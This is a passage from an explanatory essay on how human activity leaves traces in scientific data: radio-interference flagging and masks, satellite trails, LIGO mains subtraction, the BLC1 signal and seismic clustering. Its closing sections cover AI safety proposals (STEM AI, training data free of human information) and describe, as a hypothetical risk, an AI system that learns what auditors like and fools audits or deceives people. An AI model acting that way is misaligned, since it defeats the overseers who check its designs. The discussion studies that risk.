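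A physics-based experiment shows that such errors in sea temperature data can also affect simulated air temperatures. *DCENT-I* (Chan, 2026) describes a temperature dataset that jointly corrects for station changes, dropped decimals, wartime readings and the early cold period. *Biases in Historical SSTs Propagate to Key Metrics of Radiative Balance* (Lenssen, Chan and colleagues, 2026) compares runs of the same atmospheric model using sea temperatures from this dataset and from an older one. The corrected sea temperatures produced more realistic temperature trends over land.

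## What remains after scientists remove human interference?

The climate scientists who found the dropped decimals could add back 0.45°C because they knew how the error arose. Radio astronomers rarely know the exact strength of an interfering signal, so they usually discard the affected samples. They call this flagging, and they call the record of discarded samples a mask.

A telescope's software arranges the data in a grid, with time along one side, frequency along the other and a signal strength in each cell. A television channel raises the signal strength in a band of frequencies for as long as the telescope receives the channel, while a spark from an electric fence raises it across many frequencies for an instant. The simplest flagging method marks every cell above a fixed threshold.

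Suppose a grid has a million cells, receiver noise has a standard deviation of 1 unit, and interference adds 4 units to 2% of the cells.

| Threshold | Clean cells discarded | Cells with interference missed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22,300 | 460 |
| 3 | 1,300 | 3,200 |
| 4 | 30 | 10,000 |
| 5 | fewer than 1 | 16,800 |

At a threshold of 3, the missed interference raises the average of the remaining cells by about 0.008 units, eight times the random error of that average. The threshold also removes the highest clean cells but not the lowest, which lowers the average by about 0.004 units. Offringa, de Bruyn and colleagues warn in *Post-correlation radio frequency interference classification methods* (2010) that this second bias can make the measured brightness of astronomical sources wrong.

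A yes-or-no mark also doesn't record how uncertain the decision was. By Bayes' rule, a cell that reads exactly 3 in this example has a 53% chance of containing interference, so discarding it is almost as likely to remove clean data as interference. In *Interference Meets Inference*, Ducharme, Li and colleagues (2026) developed a method that keeps the probability. It fits a smooth curve to each night's background while estimating how common and how bright the interference is. They tried it on 2014 data from the Murchison Widefield Array (MWA), a low-frequency telescope in Western Australia. The labels were similar to those from an existing yes-or-no method, but later stages of the analysis can take the uncertainty into account.

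### Joining neighbouring cells

Interference usually covers several neighbouring cells, which makes it easier to find. If the 4-unit signal lasts for four cells, averaging those cells halves the noise. A threshold of 2 on the average then misses only about three bursts in 100,000 and wrongly marks the same share of clean groups.

Offringa and his co-authors built this idea into a method called SumThreshold, which the flagging program AOFlagger uses. It works in four steps.

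1. Fit a smooth surface to the grid as an estimate of the sky, and subtract it.
2. Mark every single cell above a threshold χ₁.
3. Average neighbouring cells, along time and along frequency, in groups of 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 64. Mark any group whose average exceeds the threshold for its size.
4. Fit the surface again without the marked cells and repeat with lower thresholds, about five times in all.

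The threshold for a group of M cells is

χ_M = χ₁ / 1.5^(log₂ M)

so it falls by a third each time the group doubles. Starting from 6 times the noise in one cell, the thresholds are 6, 4, 2.7, 1.8, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.5. The noise in an average falls by slightly less with each doubling, a factor of √2, so the test becomes a little more sensitive for long groups.

Strong interference could make this method mark clean cells too. For example, six cells might have the values 0, 0, 5, 6, 0 and 0, with thresholds of 7 for a single cell, 5 for the average of two and 1.8 for the average of six. Neither high cell exceeds 7, but their average of 5.5 exceeds 5, so the method marks both. The average of all six is 1.83, which exceeds 1.8, so the method would also mark the four clean cells. To prevent this, the software replaces the values of cells it has already marked with the current threshold, 1.8, before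 it averages the larger group. The new average is 0.6, so the clean cells stay unmarked.

In simple simulations, SumThreshold found about 95% of the interference while wrongly marking about 0.1% of clean cells. *An interference detection strategy for Apertif based on AOFlagger 3* (2023) extends it to grids that already have gaps, skipping them so that the software can join interference on either side. The smooth surface is the method's main weakness, because pulsars and strong spectral lines are not smooth.

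### Neural networks

Newer flaggers treat the grid as a picture and learn what interference looks like. Gong, White and colleagues (2026), in *MARS*, trained a small network (about 271,000 parameters) on artificial interference, so they knew exactly which cells it covered. In a test on 15,000 patches of data, 99.5% of the cells the network marked did contain interference. Its F1 score, which combines that figure with the share of interference found, was 0.978 out of 1, implying that it found about 96% of the interference.

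Scores on real observations are much lower. *The Potential Impact of Neuromorphic Computing on Radio Telescope Observatories* (2026) lists results for a notoriously difficult dataset from LOFAR, a European low-frequency telescope. AOFlagger has an F1 score of 0.57, and conventional neural networks score from about 0.51 to 0.68. The list does not include MARS, so these results do not show how much worse MARS would do on real observations. Nobody knows for certain which cells of a real observation are bad, so these scores also depend on the quality of the labels.

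### Finding a line in an image

Satellite trails are easier to describe than most radio interference because they are straight. A line in an image has an angle θ and a distance d from the centre, and every point (x, y) on it satisfies

d = x cos θ + y sin θ

The Hough transform converts each bright pixel into a curve on a graph of θ against d. The curve represents all the lines that could pass through that pixel. Curves from pixels on the same trail cross at one point, which gives the trail's angle and position. *Towards photometry pipeline of the Indonesian space surveillance system* (2015) used this method to find a satellite after reducing each image to black and white.

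The Radon transform instead adds up the brightness along every possible line, so it can find a trail in which no single pixel stands out. Its drawback is that one bright star raises the total for every line that crosses it. For a program that searches Hubble images, Stark, Grogin and colleagues (2022), in *Improved Identification of Satellite Trails in ACS/WFC Imaging*, therefore replaced the sum with the median, which a few bright pixels hardly change. If the noise in one pixel is σ, the median of L pixels has a random error of about

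1.25 σ / √L

The longest line across one of Hubble's chips covers 4,580 pixels, so a trail only a tenth as bright as the noise should be detectable. In simulations, the faintest detectable trail was 0.13 times as bright as the noise, compared with 1.2 times for an earlier program.

Stark and colleagues tested the program on images in which people had marked 302 trails by eye. It found 255 of them, and many of those it missed were short lines in the corners. It also detected 46 lines that people hadn't marked. Of these, 37 were spikes of light around bright stars, which are easy to filter out, seven were other false alarms, and two were real trails that people had overlooked. In a larger set of images, the team estimated that about 10% of detections were false. The program masks a strip along each trail it finds.

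Astronomers can also remove a trail by comparing repeated exposures. Suppose a pixel reads 100, 102, 99, 101 and 950 in five exposures of the same field because a satellite crossed it in the last one. The average is 270, but the median is 101. Astronomers can use the median or discard the outlier and average the rest. Neither method works well on a faint trail that adds less than the normal variation between exposures, and both can erase a real flash that appears only once. Rejection can also miss part of a trail. Stark and colleagues found that Hubble's cosmic-ray flags covered only parts of some satellite trails, so they ignored those flags when searching for lines.

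### Subtracting the mains

Scientists can subtract some interference from gravitational-wave measurements because a second instrument records it. Mains electricity alternates 60 times a second in North America and 50 times in Europe, and small changes in the supply voltage affect the detectors' electronics. *Improving the Sensitivity of Advanced LIGO Using Noise Subtraction* (2018) describes three sensors at each LIGO observatory, called witness sensors, that record the voltage of the three-phase supply.

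The software cannot simply subtract the voltage, because the electronics change its size and timing. It subtracts a filtered version:

cleaned(t) = d(t) − Σ w_k x(t − k)

Here d is the detector's output, x is the voltage, and the sum combines the current voltage with recent ones. *Improving astrophysical parameter estimation via offline noise subtraction for Advanced LIGO* (2018) explains that the software chooses the weights w_k that minimize the average square of the cleaned output. Gravitational waves are unrelated to the mains voltage, so this removes the hum and leaves almost all of the waves. If the filtered voltage has a correlation of 0.99 with the hum in the detector, about 2% of the hum's power remains.

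Virgo, the European detector, used a different procedure in its early science runs, according to *Reconstruction of the gravitational wave signal h(t) during the Virgo science runs* (2014). For each second of data, the software measured the frequency and phase of the mains power, generated sine waves at 50 Hz and its harmonics, and subtracted them. It then measured how strongly the mains was affecting the detector and used the result to process the next second of data.

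These updates matter because both the mains and the detector vary. In one set of 210 samples, LIGO's 60 Hz line moved between 59.969 and 60.053 Hz as the load on the North American grid changed. *Adaptive cancellation of mains power interference in continuous gravitational wave searches* (2024) reports these figures and notes that plausible astrophysical signals lie close to this line, so physicists cannot ignore that part of the spectrum. The detectors' alignment also drifts, which changes how strongly noise gets in. For some candidate events found in 2019, LIGO's analysts made an extra correction for changes in the effect of the mains, as *GWTC-2* (2020) describes.

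Scientists subtract the power grid's hum from detector data using a second recording, made by witness sensors, that contains almost nothing but the hum. An archive that includes the witness recordings therefore holds a better record of the power grid than the uncleaned detector data would.

### Interference too faint to flag

A flagger can mark only interference that stands out from the noise at the time of flagging. Astronomers then average many hours of data, which reduces the noise and can expose interference that was hidden. The search for hydrogen from the early universe is especially vulnerable because the hydrogen signal is four to five orders of magnitude fainter than typical radio sources.

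In *Evidence of Ultra-faint Radio Frequency Interference*, Wilensky, Morales and colleagues (2023) looked for this residue in MWA data. They first used a sensitive flagger called SSINS. It subtracts each two-second sample from the next, so that the slowly changing sky signal cancels out, and averages the size of the differences over all pairs of antennas. It then searches for the shapes of known interference, including those of four television channels.

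Interference tends to come in clusters, so the team reasoned that observations from which SSINS had removed interference probably also contained fainter interference. They sorted these observations into 80 groups and matched each group with observations of the same part of the sky in which SSINS had found nothing. Excess power appeared in 32 of the cleaned groups and 14 of the others, though the team identified it by inspection, so these counts depend partly on judgement. The excess was generally worse when the telescope pointed west, where there are more towns and transmitters. When the team put flagged data back into one group, the excess grew and kept the same shape. These two results make interference the most likely cause.

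Most of the affected groups contained an hour of data or less, and the excess did not always appear in longer averages. Signals from different sources may partly cancel over many nights. Wilensky and colleagues warn that some interference could still be so faint that it shows up only when researchers combine a very large part of the data, such as half, though they do not claim to have seen any this faint. Removing it would mean discarding much of the dataset.

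Strict cleaning already discards most of the data. The team started with 98.56 hours of observations and kept 39.98 after excluding those with disturbed or unmeasured conditions in the upper atmosphere. Removing interference left 14.68 hours. *Strategy for mitigation of systematics for EoR experiments* (2024) reports that another MWA project kept only a quarter of its observations, or 72 hours, after rejecting every observation in which SSINS marked more than 25% of the data.

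Steady local sources are hard to flag because their signals don't change sharply over time or frequency. At NenuFAR, a low-frequency radio telescope in France, astronomers discarded data from the most affected pairs of antennas, but the remaining data still contained weak interference. In *Near-field imaging of local interference in radio interferometric data*, Munshi, Mertens and colleagues (2025) located two sources from the curvature of their waves, which is noticeable only when a source is close. One was a building that houses electronics, where the team found a hole in the radio shielding. Its signal switched on and off regularly, possibly with the air conditioners' cooling cycle. The other was at an inactive antenna station, and the team could not explain it.

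### Damage to the signal

Cleaning can also remove the signal that astronomers want. Gong and colleagues added artificial pulses to clean data and penalised their network for marking them as interference. The trained network still discarded 2.4% of the pulses' energy, and 3.6% when there was interference nearby. These are averages, and a single loss can be much worse. *Enhancing Fast Radio Transient Detection with Mask R-CNN Image Segmentation* (2025) describes a real burst, recorded by the MeerKAT telescope in South Africa, that the search software missed because an earlier filter had badly damaged it. The filter removes signals that arrive at all frequencies at once, as local interference usually does.

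Flaggers can also mistake natural emission for interference. In *Survey and Monitoring of ASKAP's RFI Environment and Trends I*, Lourenço, Chippendale and colleagues (2023) found that ASKAP's software discarded about 1.5% of the data in the band that international rules protect for observing hydrogen. They suspect that strong hydrogen emission triggered the flagger.

Even a mask that covers only bad data can create a false signal. Suppose the sky's brightness rises smoothly across four channels (10.0, 10.1, 10.2 and 10.3) and software averages them to get 10.15. If the mask removes the last channel, the average is 10.10. The error is only 0.5%, but it differs from one average to the next, and those irregular steps can hide a hydrogen signal thousands of times fainter than the sky around it.

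In *The impact of interference excision*, Offringa, Mertens and Koopmans (2019) measured this effect by applying the mask from a real 14-hour LOFAR observation to a simulated sky with no interference. Although the mask covered only 1.12% of the data, the false power it created could exceed realistic predictions for the hydrogen signal, and more observing time did not substantially reduce it. The team reduced the false power about a thousandfold, mainly by filling each gap from nearby samples and changing how the software weighted the data.

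### What the mask records

A mask stores the time and frequency of everything the flagger marked, so it can preserve the pattern of human activity after the interference is removed. In *Multidimensional RFI Framework for Characterising Radio Astronomy Observatories*, Sihlangu, Oozeer and Bassett (2020) analysed flags from about 1,500 hours of MeerKAT observations. The software had marked an average of 23% of the data, and the share varied by up to 4 percentage points over the day. It rose at 7 am local time and dipped at noon and 4 pm. The team compares the dips with lunch and the end of the working day, but claims only a correlation, and the data for the noon dip were noisy. The evidence about aircraft is clearer, because flags at five frequencies in an aviation band increased during the day and fell at night.

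Television leaves a similar pattern in the flagged data. In Wilensky and colleagues' data, flags for three channels were about equally common, while flags for a fourth appeared in only 3.5% of observations. Fewer stations in Western Australia broadcast on that channel, but the telescope also covered less than half of it. The flags often came in clusters, and the intervals between some clusters suggested that several aircraft were following the same route and reflecting the broadcasts.

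Not every mask shows the working day. *The LOFAR radio environment* (2012) found no significant difference between day and night in that telescope's flags.

Masks also depend on the software that makes them. At ASKAP, flags in the mobile phone bands increased each year from 2019, but separate interference monitors showed no such rise. Lourenço and colleagues suggest that the flagging software may have improved. They also found fewer flags in one set of aviation bands in 2019 and 2020 than in later years, and call this consistent with pandemic travel restrictions. The restrictions cannot explain the low figure for 2019, so the flags are weak evidence of a fall in air traffic.

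Some parts of a mask come from people's knowledge of transmitters. MeerKAT's standard processing masks certain phone, aircraft and satellite navigation frequencies for antennas up to a kilometre apart, whatever the data contain. Sihlangu and colleagues had to switch this fixed mask off to see what the flagger would detect without it. ASKAP's software uses a database of known transmitters, and the observatory discards everything between 1,149 and 1,293 MHz because of navigation satellites.

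A single flag carries very little information about human activity. If software marked 25% of cells by day and 21% by night, one flag would provide only about 0.0016 bits of information about whether it was day or night. But MeerKAT can record 4,096 frequencies for each of 2,016 pairs of antennas, so even a few minutes of observation produce many millions of flags. Together they can carry much more information, though not in proportion to their number, because one aircraft can trigger thousands of them.

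Deleting the mask file would not always remove this information. MARS sets every marked cell to 128, while the other cells vary around 128 with a standard deviation of about 6, so a block of identical values would show where the interference had been. Similarly, a blank strip across a telescope image preserves the angle of the satellite trail it replaced, which is a clue to the satellite's orbit.

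### Changes that no filter can remove

Scientists cannot remove fossil carbon by flagging or subtraction, because it is part of the sample. A carbon-12 atom from coal is identical to one from a forest, so a laboratory cannot sort the atoms in a leaf by origin and measure only the natural ones.

Scientists can still estimate what the reading would have been without people, as the North Atlantic team did for carbon-13 in seawater. The accuracy of the corrected value is limited by the model used to calculate it, and the model needs a record of what people emitted or how the air changed as a result. Anyone with the corrected value and the correction can recover the original trace exactly by reversing the calculation, but no one can recover the contents of a discarded cell from its mask.

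## What can be learned about people from these traces alone?

Scientists identified most of the traces described so far with outside help, such as an oven's service manual, phone data or a list of song tempos. Someone who had only the measurements and had never heard of people would have none of that help. The astronomer Carl Sagan and his colleagues tried to put themselves in this position in December 1990, when NASA's Galileo spacecraft passed 960 km above Earth on its way to Jupiter. Sagan had persuaded NASA to point the spacecraft's instruments at Earth to see whether they would reveal life.

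The team published the results in *Nature* in 1993. Dorrian (2023), in *Carl Sagan detected life on Earth 30 years ago*, describes the study as a control experiment because it tested a method on a planet already known to have life. According to Scientific American's *How Would We Know There's Life on Earth?*, the team treated life as the "hypothesis of last resort" and so considered non-living causes first.

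Galileo's infrared instrument found oceans, polar ice and temperatures between −30 and 18°C on Earth, which would allow life but do not prove it. It also found far more oxygen than on any other known planet, together with about one part per million of methane. NASA's *The Sagan Criteria for Life Revisited* (1999) explains that methane soon reacts with oxygen, so something must keep replacing it. Darker areas of land absorbed red light in a way that plants do but no known mineral does, which was also evidence of life, though none of these findings was evidence of people.

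The spacecraft's pictures showed no cities or clear examples of farming, although more than five billion people lived on Earth. The sharpest images were of the Australian desert and Antarctica, and the spacecraft came closest in daylight, when city lights were invisible.

Only the radio instrument found evidence of technology. Lightning and the charged gas around the Earth produce radio waves over a wide range of frequencies, but Galileo picked up narrow-band signals at fixed frequencies. The signals were also modulated, meaning that the waves varied in a pattern, like those a transmitter uses to carry information. Sagan's team knew of no natural process that would produce such signals.

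A reader who knew physics but not people could make the same inference. The team already knew what a radio station was, so the test was not truly blind. As a check, the same instruments found no artificial radio signals when Galileo flew past the Moon in 1992. Dorrian also points out that a flyby at any time before the twentieth century would have found no definite evidence of civilisation. A spacecraft passing two thousand years ago would have missed the Roman lead then falling on Greenland.

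### How far away the evidence reaches

Sheikh, Huston and colleagues (2025), in *Earth Detecting Earth*, calculated how far away existing or planned instruments could detect Earth's technology. For a radio signal the distance is

d = √[ EIRP / (4π × SNR × SEFD) × √(τ/Δν) ]

EIRP is the power a transmitter would need to appear as bright if it radiated equally in all directions. SNR is the required signal-to-noise ratio, which the team set at 5, and SEFD is the receiver's noise expressed as the strength of a radio source. τ is the observing time, and Δν is the signal's bandwidth.

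Narrow bandwidth explains much of radio's advantage. A transmitter that puts all its power into 0.01 Hz can be detected about 210 times as far away as one that spreads the same power over 20 MHz, if the receiver's channels match the signal's bandwidth.

| Trace | Greatest distance for detection |
|---|---|
| Planetary radar | 12,000 light-years |
| Transmissions to distant spacecraft | 65 light-years |
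| Nitrogen dioxide in the air | 5.7 light-years |
| Mobile phone networks | 4.0 light-years |
| City lights | 0.036 light-years |
| Heat from Hong Kong | about 30 times the distance to the Sun |
| Apollo landers on the Moon | 8,600 km |

The radar figure is based on the beam of the Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico, which collapsed in 2020. An observer would have to be in the beam during one of the telescope's occasional transmissions. None of these signals has yet travelled more than several tens of light-years.

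Two of the other figures are probably too high. The nitrogen dioxide estimate assumes 300 hours of observation with a planned space telescope, a cloudless planet and the peak concentration of 1980, which was two to three times today's. The team took that peak from the US Environmental Protection Agency and treated it as global, but the agency's trend data come from sites in the United States, where the air is more polluted than the world average. For mobile networks, the formula gives a detection range of only about 0.8 light-years if the signal is 20 MHz wide, the maximum that the paper mentions. The nearest star is 4.2 light-years away, so the phone networks of a twin Earth there would be slightly out of range by the published figure and about five times too far away by the lower one.

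### An apparent signal from Proxima Centauri

A radio signal that appeared to come from Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, turned out to be human-made. The Parkes telescope observed the star for 26 hours in April and May 2019, and a project called Breakthrough Listen searched the data for alien technology. The telescope recorded the signal on 29 April, near 982 MHz, and the project named it BLC1.

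Smith, Price and colleagues (2021), in *A radio technosignature search towards Proxima Centauri resulting in a signal-of-interest*, describe how the signal BLC1 passed the first filters. The telescope pointed at the star for about 30 minutes, then at a reference source elsewhere in the sky for about five, and repeated the sequence. A signal from the star should disappear when the telescope turns away, while local interference usually still enters through the sidelobes. Software found 4,172,702 narrowband signals, of which 5,160 appeared towards the star but not towards the reference sources. The team inspected these by eye and discarded any that showed up faintly in the reference observations or resembled known interference, which left only BLC1.

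BLC1 was less than 4 Hz wide, narrower than any known natural source could produce. Its frequency drifted by about 0.03 Hz per second, as it would if the transmitter and the telescope were accelerating relative to each other. It lasted for hours, much longer than an aircraft or a low satellite stays in view. Regulators reserve the band for aircraft navigation, but no registered transmitter within 1,000 km used that frequency. BLC1 would have been about three times harder to detect in the reference observations, which were shorter and noisier, but it should still have been visible.

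Sheikh, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of the Breakthrough Listen signal of interest blc1*, exposed the interference by looking at other frequencies. If one device produces several signals, they should all drift by the same fraction of their frequency. The team found 111 other signals that did so at the start of the observation, and 36 of them followed almost the same curve over the following hours. Another 27 mirrored it, drifting down where BLC1 drifted up. All the lookalikes also appeared in the reference observations, so they were local.

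Electronics can create such families through intermodulation. When two signals with frequencies f₁ and f₂ pass through a circuit that distorts them, the output also contains frequencies

f = m f₁ + n f₂

where m and n are positive or negative whole numbers. If f₁ is steady and f₂ drifts upwards, the output drifts upwards when n is positive and downwards when n is negative, which accounts for the mirror images.

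Three signals resembling BLC1, near 712, 856 and 1,062 MHz, differed from it in frequency by whole multiples of 2.000004 MHz, a typical frequency for a clock in digital electronics. Archived data from other days provided the strongest evidence of a link, because the three signals appeared when fainter versions of BLC1 did and were absent otherwise.

BLC1's brightness apparently varied in step with the telescope's movements by coincidence. This is unlikely for any one signal, but there may have been hundreds of related ones, and the filters selected the one that looked most like a transmission from far away. Nobody has identified the device responsible. As with the perytons, a reader who had never heard of people would have been right to infer technology from this signal but could easily have placed it around the wrong star.

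### Trained models and the labels behind them

Machine learning offers another way to find out what the measurements alone contain, because a model can begin with no knowledge of people. But labels, the answers that people attach to training examples, can give it some of that knowledge. If a model learns to tell apart recordings marked "earthquake" and "lorry", its success shows that the two differ in the data, but not that a model trained without labels would divide the recordings in the same way.

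*Deep-Learning-Based Noise Suppression for Earthquake Monitoring in an Urban Setting* retrained a program called DeepDenoiser to remove city vibration from earthquake recordings, using a large catalogue of labelled urban noise and a separate set of labelled earthquake signals.

Other models are trained to recognise only earthquakes. In *Detecting Urban Earthquakes with the San Fernando Valley Nodal Array*, Omojola and Persaud (2025) used one to search a month of recordings from 140 sensors in Los Angeles. It had been trained on small earthquakes, including some from a noisy industrial area, to detect the arrival of the two main kinds of earthquake wave. It found 62 earthquakes, 36 of which the regional network had missed.

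The model also marked about 1,400 possible arrivals per sensor per day, or roughly six million over the month. Even if every sensor had recorded both waves from all 62 earthquakes, the earthquakes would account for fewer than 20,000 of these. The team discarded isolated detections and those that did not cross the array at a plausible speed for an earthquake wave. Many of the discarded detections were probably human vibration, which the model had no category for.

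Clustering needs no labels, because the software groups recordings by similarity. In *Identifying Different Classes of Seismic Noise Signals Using Unsupervised Learning*, Johnson, Ben‐Zion and colleagues sorted each second of data from a dense array into one of five classes of noise. They still had to choose which features of the vibration to compare.

Neural networks can also learn the features. *Urban seismic noise identified with deep embedded clustering using a dense array* (Snover, 2020) used 161 hours of recordings from 5,200 sensors in Long Beach, California. A network called an autoencoder learned to compress pictures of how the vibration's spectrum changed over time into a few numbers each, and to rebuild the pictures from those numbers. A second step grouped the compressed versions.

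The network grouped the signals without labels, and people then examined the groups to work out their likely sources. In *Classification of Urban Seismic Noise Using Unsupervised Machine Learning*, Snover and Johnson list several sources they already knew were present, including cars, aircraft, industrial machinery and survey trucks that shake the ground to map the rock below. They had chosen a recording full of human vibration, so the result is weak evidence of whether a model would separate human signals from natural ones.

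The groups do not always match categories people would use. In *AI‐Based Unmixing of Medium and Source Signatures From Seismograms*, one cluster of urban recordings appeared mainly during the coldest weather, which the researchers attributed to frost in the ground. But the cluster was also slightly more common at weekends, which frost cannot explain. The researchers suggest that traffic changed the shape of the frost signals, and that a recording of traffic on frozen ground could fall into either of two clusters. The data contained information about the working week, but no single cluster represented it cleanly.

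Clustering can also group vibrations from human activity in a way that suggests a natural cause. *Low-frequency tremor-like episodes before the 2023 MW 7.8 Türkiye earthquake* describes episodes that clustering found in recordings from the months before the earthquake. They resumed about six months before the main shock and could have been mistaken for a warning, but the study linked them to cement quarrying.

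The choice of clustering method also affects the groups. *Exploring Unsupervised Clustering of Seismic Noise Sources in Urban DAS Data* (Kiel, Hadziioannou and Hammer, 2024) compares several methods on vibration recorded along 12 km of optical fibre and recommends choosing one according to the scientific goal. Even groups found without labels therefore partly reflect what their users want to know.

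Self-supervised models come closest to learning from these traces alone, because they train by reconstructing or predicting parts of their own data. Snover's autoencoder is a small example. There appears to be no published test of whether the large self-supervised models of seismic, sky and weather data encode human activity. The study of the astronomy model AION-1 looked for properties of galaxies, not for signs of people. Scientists found the rest-day dips in nitrogen dioxide by sorting satellite data by day of the week, so the dips don't show what a model would learn on its own.

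### From existence to thought

The findings, from least to most revealing, are that people exist, where they are and how many there are, when they are active, what they build, what happened on particular dates, how they live, and what they think. Narrowband radio is strong evidence that someone with technology exists. Findings later in the list need more data and, increasingly, more outside knowledge.

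The Cassini spacecraft's flyby in August 1999 shows how radio can reveal location. Fischer and Rucker, in *Man–Made Radio Emissions Recorded by Cassini/RPWS During Earth Flyby*, report that it picked up shortwave stations in Asia and Australia as it approached, then stations in South America as it left. For about 20 minutes in between, above the South Pacific, most of the signals disappeared. A spacecraft at height h has a direct line only to places within a distance

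R = R_E arccos( R_E / (R_E + h) )

along the ground, where R_E is the Earth's radius. At Cassini's lowest height of 1,186 km, this is about 3,600 km.

Electrically charged gas in the upper atmosphere shrinks the circle further, especially for low frequencies, because it reflects waves that strike it at a shallow angle. Signals near 9.4 MHz stopped when the calculated radius was 3,710 km, and Brisbane was 3,560 km away. A reader could use such timings to place transmitters near the edge of a circle, and further flybys would narrow their positions. The method is rough, because strong South American signals returned while the continent was still 6,000 km away, probably after bouncing within the atmosphere. Fischer and Rucker identified the stations with the help of published frequency tables, which the reader would not have.

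The number of people is much harder to infer. Brightly lit urban areas cover 0.05% of the Earth's surface, or about 250,000 square kilometres, according to Sheikh and colleagues' 2025 paper, but the light does not show how many people share each building. Total carbon dioxide emissions don't reveal the population either, because the 38.2 billion tonnes forecast from fossil fuels and cement in 2026 could come from eight billion people emitting 4.8 tonnes each or from 800 million emitting 48.

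A timetable is easier to find, because the spectrum of a long vibration record from a city would show a peak at one cycle every seven days, even to a reader who had never heard of a week. About 135 days of data would be enough to distinguish this period from the 7.4-day quarter of the Moon's cycle. A daily cycle is less informative because temperature also changes every day, with or without people. *Multi-scale clustering and source separation of InSight mission seismic data* (2023) applied unlabelled methods to recordings from Mars, which has a daily temperature cycle and no inhabitants.

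Nitrogen dioxide data would also show that different regions rest on different days. Someone with only these data could not tell whether the reason was religion, a shared power supply or something else.

Radio frequencies can suggest that the people who built a technology shared a standard of time, though not that they called it the second. The interference related to BLC1 included strong signals at 1,200 and 1,400 MHz and gaps that were multiples of 2 and 15 MHz. These are all whole multiples of a single frequency, whatever unit of time the reader uses.

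The measurements also record particular events, usually without enough detail to identify them. The 2020 lockdowns appear in ground vibration as a drop in activity that spread from country to country, but a reader couldn't tell from the vibration that a virus was the cause. Thomas (2025) mentions concerts and sports games among the urban events that seismologists have recorded. A reader would need other information to identify these, as with the Hamburg concerts. Cassini's recordings include two brief emissions from HAARP, a research transmitter in Alaska, and one from a Russian facility called SURA, but someone without a list of transmitters couldn't explain the three signals.

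Conclusions about culture are mostly guesses. Sheikh and colleagues consider how a distant observer might interpret Earth's traces, and several could be read in opposite ways. Heavy use of radio could mean that the inhabitants cannot sense radio waves, since they would otherwise live in constant noise, or that they use radio because they can sense it. A rapid change in the atmosphere could come from reckless industry or a deliberate attempt to remake the planet. City lights are clearer evidence, because they suggest that people see visible light, are active at night and live close together. Sheikh and colleagues also suggest that clusters of lights could imply particular kinds of hierarchy, but the same lights would fit many forms of government.

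None of the measurements described so far shows what anyone believed, wanted or found convincing. The recovery of the ozone layer comes closest, and the paper takes it as a sign that people were aware of their effect on the planet. But the harmful gases could also have declined because their makers ran out of a raw material or found a cheaper substitute.

Broadcasts could in principle be an exception, because the interfering waves may carry speech, but most scientific records do not preserve it. Recording speech requires thousands of samples a second. Cassini's receiver stepped through 72 frequencies and spent 20 milliseconds on each, so it returned to a given frequency at most once every 1.4 seconds. The data used to find BLC1 contain one signal-strength value for each 4 Hz channel about every 17 seconds.

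Raw voltage recordings, which the BLC1 team describe as extremely demanding to store, can preserve the radio wave itself and therefore any speech it carries. Someone who recovered the speech would have to learn an unknown language without a dictionary, and no one appears to have published an attempt to do this from a telescope's archive.

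## Can purely physical training data be free of information about people?

Seismometer data can show that a city rests one day in seven, but not what its residents believe. This difference matters to AI safety researchers who want powerful systems without a human model, meaning a representation that lets a system predict what people think, want or do. Physical data might contain traces of people but too little information to build such a model.

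STEM AI, a 2020 proposal, is an example of domain-restricted AI, which learns a limited subject and little or nothing about people. Developers would train a system only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools, which examine a model's internal workings, to check that it was not reasoning about anything else. The hope is that such a system could solve problems like protein folding without learning enough about people to deceive them.

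### The case for leaving people out

Kumar and Garrabrant's argument about audits is based on mutual information, which measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. *Thoughts on Human Models* compares an AI system to a student. A good exam score is strong evidence that a student knows the subject, unless the student prepared by studying past exams. Similarly, a design that looks good to a human auditor is weaker evidence of quality if the system has learned what auditors like.

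Leaving out human models would not remove this problem entirely. If developers reject every design that looks wrong and then adjust the system, they gradually select for systems whose flaws they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant expected this pressure to be weaker because it acts only when developers revise the system, not throughout training.

They argue that bugs are worse in a system that knows what people value. If a programmer accidentally reversed a plus or minus sign, a system meant to satisfy human preferences might work against them. The same mistake in a system that solves abstract puzzles would be less connected to anything people care about. A system that protects human values could also attract threats, since someone could harm what it values to make it comply.

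The main drawback of STEM AI is that it would be less useful, because people usually describe tasks vaguely and rely on the listener to understand what they want. Kumar and Garrabrant conceded that nobody had shown how to use a superhuman theorem prover, for example, to improve the future. STEM AI also could not help researchers make later AI systems follow human wishes, because it would have no information about those wishes, yet its inventions might make more dangerous systems easier to build.

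Even abstract puzzles leak a little about their makers, as Kumar and Garrabrant conceded, and measurements usually leak more.

### Would other makers produce the same data?

In 2022 the researcher David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, proposed a strict condition for preventing such leaks. According to *Side-channels*, developers should train a system only on inputs that would be just as likely in a universe where the system's makers and the laws of physics were different. In his example, the makers are octopus minds made of organosilicon, and atoms obey the Bohr model, an early theory in which electrons circle the nucleus in fixed orbits.

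Bayes' rule shows why the condition works. For two possible kinds of maker, M₁ and M₂, and an input x,

P(M₁|x) / P(M₂|x) = [P(x|M₁) / P(x|M₂)] × [P(M₁) / P(M₂)]

If x is equally likely under both, the first ratio on the right is 1, and seeing x does not change the odds, no matter how intelligent the system is.

The two parts of the condition protect different information. An accurate helium spectrum reveals nothing about who measured it, but it would show that the Bohr model is wrong, because the model predicts that spectrum incorrectly. The spectrum could therefore help a system learn real chemistry without helping it learn about people.

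| Data | Would other makers change it? | Would other physics change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Go games that a program plays against itself | Only through the choice of game and settings | No |
| Generic physics simulation | Only through the choice of equations, shapes and settings | Yes, if the makers simulate their own physics |
| Raw seismogram | Yes | Yes |
| Carbon dioxide series | Yes | Yes |

Go is Dalrymple's best example. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that the game-playing program AlphaZero used no human data and learned only from the rules and its own play. Strictly speaking, Go still carries a little information about people, because they invented it and settled on a 19 by 19 board, and a different kind of mind might have chosen another game.

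But this leak is limited, because a computer generates the games from the rules, a program and random numbers, and the games cannot contain more information about the makers than those inputs do. If the rules and program take up 10 kilobytes and the random numbers contain no information about the makers, the limit is 80,000 bits, however many games the computer plays. The true amount is probably far smaller, since most details of the program cannot be recovered from the games.

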